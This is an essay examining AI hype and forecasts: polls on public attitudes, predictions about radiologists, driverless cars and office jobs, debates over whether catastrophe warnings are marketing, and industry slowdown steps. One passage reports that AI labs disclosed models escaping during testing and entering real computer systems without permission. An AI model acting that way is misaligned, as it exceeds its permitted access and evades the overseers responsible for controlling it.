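People can accept a company's claims about its product without welcoming the product's effects. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether the tools helped their productivity. Of all adults, 30% were users who said yes, 5% said the tools hurt it and 14% saw no difference, so about six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive. But only 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society. Promotion may have sold subscriptions without convincing people that AI would benefit society.

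Believing companies' claims about AI can even make people warier of it. Someone who thinks AI is a gimmick has little reason to mind how fast it improves, but someone who believes it will soon do most office work has a strong reason to. People can also want a slowdown because they think AI is unreliable and companies are forcing it on them. A poll only about speed counts both groups in the same 64%.

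The industry has always mixed warnings with promotion. By September 2026, Ortutay and Sanders write, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. Such a warning may persuade people who distrust executives, because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. The public has heard from the same industry that AI will cure diseases, take jobs and possibly end humanity, so there is little reason to expect enthusiasm.

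None of this rules out an effect of promotion, since Americans might have been even more negative without it, and nobody can observe what they would have believed. Optimism could be highest in some countries because promotion worked there or because people there had more to gain.

Many of these beliefs may also be shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have felt that nothing could be done, and others were probably repeating something they had heard, without believing it firmly enough to change how they vote.

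## What happened when experts predicted the end of particular jobs?

Forecasts that a particular job will disappear let researchers study what people do as well as what they say in polls, because students choose careers, politicians write laws and companies spend money with such forecasts in mind. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was wrong about the job itself, while carmakers' forecasts of driverless cars were mainly wrong about the date. Journalists and critics misreported the best-known estimate of jobs at risk from automation, and a 2025 warning about entry-level office work still has more than three years to run. The driverless car forecasts had the largest effect on behaviour, at least in money spent. Fear of AI clearly changed what students told researchers about radiology, but evidence that it changed what they did is much harder to find.

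### Radiologists

Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, writes that nobody on stage objected, including Bengio and another leading AI researcher, Rich Sutton.

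Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would read scans better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice makes sense only if reading scans is nearly all that radiologists do and hospitals would let software do it alone.

The prediction came true quickly on benchmarks. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Working well in hospitals is harder, because a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

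Some of the evidence against the advice already existed in 2016. A 2012 study of three hospitals had found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though the share would be higher for those who don't teach or carry out procedures. Radiologists had also already used software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms, which US regulators approved in 1998 after trials in which doctors did better with its help. At seven clinics that adopted it, doctors performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. So Hinton was overclaiming even by the standards of 2016.

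The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the last ten years, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Demand for scans has also grown, partly because AI tools have made them cheaper and faster to produce. Demand rose in a similar way after American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists could report faster, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose 60% in eight years.

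In late November 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) still described radiologists as in demand. However, the shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area mentioned in its headline is of the technologists who operate the scanners, and Hinton's advice was about radiologists.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is a fair defence of his prediction but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which would have left the country with fewer of them when it needed more.

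#### Did students listen?

Medical students worried about AI's effect on radiology. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of students at all 17 Canadian medical schools. Of the 322 who answered, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them. One in six of those who would otherwise have put radiology first had ruled it out because of AI. That was only about a dozen people, but *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* (Reeder and Lee, 2022) found the same proportion across 32 American schools. *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Residency Selection by Medical Students* (Atalay, Baird and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys at one school in 2017 and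 2021. Both times, 23% said they wouldn't consider radiology because new technology would make it obsolete.

Despite what these students said, US applications to train in diagnostic radiology rose by 39% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 cycles and set a record, according to *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears*. Part of the rise was a recovery from an earlier slump. Before Hinton spoke, a medical student wrote in *Diagnostic Imaging* about hearing warnings that radiologists' jobs and pay were in danger and that "machines are going to take over".

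The Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) has figures for the years that followed.

| Year | Training posts | Posts per 100 applicants | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 61 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 60 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 52 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |

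Students who believed Hinton and stopped applying did not cause today's shortage of radiologists, although that is a popular explanation, which Marit Health gives on its company blog. As the table shows, programmes filled 97% of their posts even in 2020, the worst year. The number of posts limits how many radiologists the country trains, so a student who decided not to apply only made room for another.

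Better evidence of an effect comes from the last few years. Applicants for diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, while applicants to all specialties fell by about 2%. Applicants for interventional radiology, whose doctors perform procedures on patients, rose by 14% in that time. This is what we'd expect if students feared software that reads images. But students also avoid a specialty once it becomes very hard to get into, as diagnostic radiology had by 2023. A specialist quoted in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* gave both explanations. Very little of the fall can be due to a remark from 2016, because by 2023 students had ChatGPT to worry about.

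Canada may be different. The share of its medical graduates who ranked radiology first fell from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2020. But the total number applying hardly changed, and six of those years came before Hinton's remark. A more recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents found that AI had discouraged a third of those interested in radiology and encouraged 13%, according to RT Medical.

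People have since used Hinton's mistake to argue against other warnings. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used it on a conservative news site to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused one task with the whole job. Huang is right about radiology, but it is only one job, and it is unusually well protected because a doctor must sign off on the work. Content moderation has no such requirement, and machines now make 94% of content removal decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

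### Drivers

The companies building driverless cars supplied most of the forecasts about them. In 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021 and that private car ownership would "all but end" by 2025, according to The Conversation. General Motors promised in 2017 to mass-produce fully autonomous vehicles in 2019, and Ford talked of deploying them widely in 2021, the television station KTVZ reports. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* reports that as late as 2017, experts in the press gave 10 million as a reliable estimate of the number of self-driving cars that would be on American roads by 2020.

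Officials repeated the dates. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, said in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021, according to the blog post *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would eventually have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that were exempt from some existing safety standards. The Senate never passed it. In November 2017 Philip Hammond, Britain's chancellor, set a goal of having driverless cars on British roads by 2021. Ford and Lyft had also named 2021, which suggests where the date came from but doesn't prove it.

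The companies soon began to scale back their plans. Tesla and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, postponed their robotaxis in 2019, according to *Driverless Cars Stall*. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Lyft had sold its own by 2021. KTVZ quotes an engineers' joke that once you have done 90% of the work, you have only 90% to go. The companies had extrapolated from the easy part, steering within a motorway lane, to everything else a driver has to handle.

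Anyone who concluded in 2021 that driverless cars were a fantasy was also wrong. Waymo, Google's sister company, started with a small taxi service in Phoenix. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The industry was right that driverless cars were coming, but its dates were off by at least five years. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership is off by longer and shows no sign of coming true. Most people who drove for a living in 2016 did not need to change careers by 2021, contrary to what the forecasts implied.

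Companies spent an estimated $100 billion on driverless vehicles between 2010 and 2021, according to The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now*. This is by far the largest change in behaviour in any of these episodes, but it doesn't clearly show that forecasts persuade people. Many of the companies that made the promises also spent the money, so both may have come from the same belief. Forecasts probably did more to persuade outside investors and officials who couldn't test the cars themselves.

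### The 47% estimate

The most quoted forecast about jobs is an estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, circulated in 2013 by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. It did not predict how many jobs would be lost. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2016) and a group of AI researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from government descriptions of each job, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity it needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and "high risk" meant above 70%.

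The result describes what machines could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and what customers will accept. The result also relies on the opinions of the people who labelled those first 70 occupations.

Critics dropped these qualifications as readily as alarmists did. *Oops* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, complained of a "techno panic". It said that Frey and Osborne had expected technology to eliminate 47% of jobs, and pointed out that this hadn't happened. Officials were often more careful. Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, reported in 2015 that a similar method put up to 15 million British jobs "at risk".

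In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% risk of automation, but Arntz and colleagues noted in a World Bank blog post that most of these clerks also deal with people face to face. The 2016 paper used survey data on the tasks of individual workers in 21 countries. The follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), put 38% of US jobs at high risk when it treated everyone in an occupation alike, and 9% when it allowed for differences between workers.

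The lower figure isn't definitive either. Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistical model. Given the same data on tasks, a model that classifies each job as automatable or not puts many more jobs at high risk than one that estimates how automatable each job is. Workers can also lose jobs that this measure rates as safe. If software does half the work of ten clerks, no clerk's job is fully automatable, but the employer may need only five of them. Employers may instead need more workers if the work becomes cheaper and customers ask for more of it, as happened in radiology.

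The press still treated the 9% estimate the way it had treated the 47% one. Reason's *Good News* stated in its headline that robots "will steal only 9 percent of jobs". A White House report in December 2016 accurately gave the estimates as a range from 9% to 47%, but a range that wide was not much help to anyone planning a training scheme.

Employment figures can show whether the ranking of occupations was useful, though they can't refute a claim about technical possibility. Between 2013 and 2018, the risk scores predicted changes in US employment no better than an older method that sorts jobs by how routine they are. Frey and Osborne also treated creative work as one of the main barriers to automation, and language models have since become good at writing. Researchers have cited the paper nearly 8,000 times, which shows that it drew attention but doesn't show that workers or employers did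 anything differently.

### Entry-level office workers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push US unemployment to 10–20%. He said "could" and gave no probability, so the warning cannot be given a Brier score, but most people have understandably treated it as a prediction.

Politicians repeated Amodei's warning within months. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley justified it by saying that experts projected AI could drive unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The figures match Amodei's, but Hawley's wording made a chief executive's warning sound like a consensus among experts.

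Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026's graduates might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with government survey data for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. The study could have missed a small effect, because a general household survey reaches few new graduates in any month.

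Overall unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei spoke. It was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Peter McCrory, Amodei's head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI was having no significant impact on the US labour market. He found that unemployment had not worsened in the occupations most exposed to Anthropic's models compared with the least exposed, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026). He expected little effect on overall unemployment for at least another year, but thought the longer term uncertain if AI began to improve itself. Data from 2026 can't settle a claim about 2030, although Lichtenberg (2026) presented McCrory's findings as a refutation in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The data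 do make the steepest version of the warning, in which the losses arrive early, look wrong.

Hiring data support Amodei's prediction more than unemployment data do. Unemployment may barely rise when companies stop recruiting juniors without laying anyone off, because people who would have taken those jobs may study longer or take other work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring. Anthropic has found tentative evidence of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who tracks employment in exposed jobs with the payroll company ADP, goes further and sees AI eroding entry-level work. But fewer openings for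 beginners in some occupations is a much smaller effect than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

The press has repeatedly picked out the most striking number. In September 2026 Anthropic described how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) covered all three, but the headline, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, gave only one figure.

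Students are already reacting to fears like these. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that students at one university were avoiding software engineering and web development because they expected AI to automate them. Many were taking AI courses or considering graduate school instead. They had seen AI write code firsthand, so their worry may not have come from Amodei or any other executive. Their actions may also differ from what they say, as seems to have happened among medical students considering radiology.

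## Are practitioners' warnings of catastrophe a form of hype?

Amodei has warned of much worse things than unemployment. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he listed losing control of AI systems and the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, and argued that companies must slow down. He also acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype for such warnings. The accusation seems odd, since companies seldom promote a product by saying that it might kill people.

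### The charge

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). His original targets were mostly critics outside the industry who believed companies' boasts about technologies such as gene editing and predicted terrible results. Others have since applied the word to people inside AI companies. A warning is not criti-hype if the abilities it assumes are real, even if it also helps to sell shares.

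In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that warnings of catastrophe can attract investors and customers. AI investors want to own the most powerful technology in history, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers may also think that software able to wipe out humanity can handle routine work such as email. A speaker can be sincere about a real danger and still be advertising, and Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

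Jacobin adds that the danger gives companies an excuse to build the technology, since they can argue that if somebody is going to build it anyway, conscientious people should build it first. That reasoning helped launch OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, an early backer, often talked about extinction.

Gary Marcus goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), arguing that a decade of warnings of catastrophe has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because venture capitalists invested billions more each time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush made more people worry. The order of events since 2022 fits that explanation better. OpenAI's founding in 2015 is a better example for the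 critics, because the company had no product then that could impress anyone.

The critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Vinsel makes a similar complaint about academics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticises scholars who denounce technology's harms but choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet.

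### The reply

Some people who warn of catastrophe have little to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has also given such warnings for years. Academics have incentives too. Marcus thinks that people who warn of extinction may have raised close to a billion dollars for their work, and frightening claims get professors on television. But these incentives are much smaller than those of a company about to go public.

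Warnings also invite regulation, which costs companies money. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports critics' reply that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. This is plausible for some rules, such as expensive licences, but much less plausible for a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders promised in response to the warnings of 2026.

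Warnings of catastrophe are bad advertising to the general public. Participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society after reading about catastrophic risks. Investors, however, may care more about how powerful a technology is than about whether people like it.

Practitioners can also mislead people by staying silent. An engineer who privately sees a one in ten chance of disaster but publicly describes only a helpful assistant is underclaiming. Bowman worried that underclaiming would leave governments with too little warning, and that concern applies here too.

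Whether a particular warning was an overclaim depends on what the evidence supported at the time, not on the motives behind it. The evidence has changed a great deal since OpenAI first made headlines by withholding a model.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening in unusually fluent prose. One sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its stated reason was that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

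Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI was more careful in its announcement, where it called withholding the full model an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University also published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

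OpenAI's description of what GPT-2 could do was accurate, and its fear about misuse was a hedged guess, but people who saw only the headlines got an overclaim. People have since misused language models in every way OpenAI listed, but they did it with much better models that anyone can use from a web page, so those abuses don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

OpenAI's next steps are harder to defend. In March 2019 it set up a profit-seeking arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model private and sold access to it, saying this would limit misuse and help pay for research. The fear of misuse may have been sincere, but by then it also justified secrecy that earned OpenAI money.

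### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so no event could show it to be false. But it is mainly a claim about priorities, so this is a less serious fault than it would be in a forecast. The philosopher Huw Price defends such claims with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one for every 10 million flights, as a very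 crude upper limit for a risk that threatens everybody.

By that standard, *Nature*'s editors needed to be almost certain the risk was negligible before dismissing warnings as "fearmongering", and they didn't have the expertise to be certain. Price claims only that those who want to set the warnings aside carry the heavier burden of proof, not that the warnings are correct.

The principle justifies taking the risk seriously and paying people to study it, but it doesn't show that the risk is high or that Altman and Amodei are the right people to manage it. Unlike Russell, they also have to explain why anyone who believes the sentence would train a larger model. Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that careful companies can't help if they leave the work to others. His answer is coherent, but it is also the excuse that Jacobin describes. Musk's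 behaviour is harder to defend. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Bengio, calling for a pause, and later that year he launched a new AI company, xAI.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

If the distraction complaint is right, people who read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

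Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

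The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
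| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, extinction headlines even made people think AI was somewhat more capable of immediate harms. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

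This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out readers' other worries, but the study, like Hou and colleagues' experiment, can't show the effect of years of coverage. It is also weaker evidence about institutions. Participants can rate two risks as high, but a parliament that spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

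### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he added. By the next evening his post had more than 115 million views.

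Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

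The claim that these people were advertising doesn't fit Coxon well. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his shares after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if his warning raised the value of the whole industry, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise its share price.

Marcus, who rejects the forecast, usefully distinguishes Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed from his warning that AI might exterminate people. Coxon was in a position to know what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account. He knew much less about how AI might exterminate people, and Marcus complains that he hadn't explained it. Coxon also overclaimed when he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", since no evidence could support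 "anything" or "any field". If he is right that executives soften their language for the press, they have been underclaiming in public, though this rests on what he says he heard in private.

The warnings of 2026 had more evidence behind them than those of 2019 or 2023. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped during testing and got into real computer systems without permission, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Altman said one of these incidents had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In October, Ioan Marc Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for a campaign group, still claimed that none of the industry's warnings, including those about losing control, had come to pass.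 That was an underclaim, although a model escaping a test is far less serious than one killing everyone.

Jones has a better case against the press, which he accuses of repeating round numbers without asking for the evidence. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10%, though the article did mention Hubinger's view that current risks are low. VandeHei and Allen were reasonable both to call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and to urge their readers, especially in Congress, to pay attention to them.

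### What "more than 10%" can mean

A surgeon can base a 10% death rate for an operation on earlier patients, but Hubinger has no earlier cases to count, so his figure expresses his degree of belief. It is still more informative than "could", because it means he thinks extinction is less likely than not but far too likely to ignore.

No one can check the figure the way people check weather forecasts, because survival would be only weak evidence against it and extinction would leave nobody to check. Suppose Hubinger gives a 10% chance that humanity won't survive the decade, a sceptic gives 1%, and an observer initially finds the two equally credible. If humanity survives, Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%. The observer's confidence in Hubinger's figure should then fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

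Price compares the problem with the Space Shuttle. Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers, who were closest to the hardware, were much nearer the truth. This is a reason to listen to insiders, but it took more than a hundred flights to show whose estimate was better.

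A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that resolved early, so their records couldn't be used to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

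Similar numbers can also be estimates of different things. Hoes and Gilardi mention an often quoted figure of 5%, the median answer in a survey of machine-learning researchers. Those researchers were estimating the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence, with no ten-year limit. Hubinger's estimate had a time limit and didn't assume that such AI would arrive. A journalist who presents the two as rival estimates of one risk is therefore mistaken.

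Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people's actions can change the chance of disaster from AI development, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a figure like Hubinger's includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, and it should fall if they respond well to the warning.

Hubinger's estimate can still support his argument for giving the problem priority, even if it is inaccurate. If it were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times higher than Price's aviation standard. But the argument does require him to be competent to judge the risk, and Marcus doubts that people who build language models know much about war, biology or how societies survive. A related objection is that anyone could demand action by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far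 from tiny, but that reply works only for people who already trust the experts.

### A six-week delay

Behaviour can provide evidence of sincerity that a number can't. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the leading laboratories might agree to slow down or pause AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. The company wanted better security and alignment first, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks.

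Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A company that was only pretending to worry would not need to do that. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

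In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Six weeks may matter a lot to a company whose competitors are three months behind, but may barely change when someone builds a dangerous system, since the competitors carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

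Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so both steps are small by his own measure.

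The AI Futures Project built the model behind the 37-day figure. Lifland and colleagues there want AI research to pause as soon as possible, and a low figure supports their case. But the figure would have to be too low by a factor of about ten for the 14-day wait to gain a year.

Critics who take the risk seriously think Amodei understates it. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect good domestic choices to make the danger very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85 km/h.

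Anthropic's financial interests complicate the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company was ahead of its competitors, preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everybody would help it stay ahead. The shares were already trading when Amodei announced the delay, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news.

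The rise fits the claim that caution sells, but it covers only one morning's trading. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but an 8% rise to $98.85 means they had already recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement. Investors may have welcomed Anthropic's caution or concluded that six weeks would cost the company very little.

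## How do practitioners' claims reach policymakers?

Practitioners have long reached officials through the press, testimony, advisory posts and the studies that officials cite. For example, Lighthill was an adviser, Feigenbaum spread his alarm about Japan's fifth-generation computers in a book, and the White House quoted Frey and Osborne's estimate of jobs at risk from automation. It is harder to show that a claim influenced a government than that it influenced investors, who can act on it within a morning. Governments take months or years and usually have several reasons for what they do. To judge whether a claim changed a decision or only justified it, we need to know what the officials wanted before they heard it.

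Officials seldom disclose where they heard a claim. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did so in 2025 after a campaign group requested the relevant documents.

### "Already next year"

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year".

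The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission what its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had based her comments about AI on. The Commission replied after about three months, citing the scientific literature and the professional knowledge of its own departments, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission also supplied the quotations it relied on.

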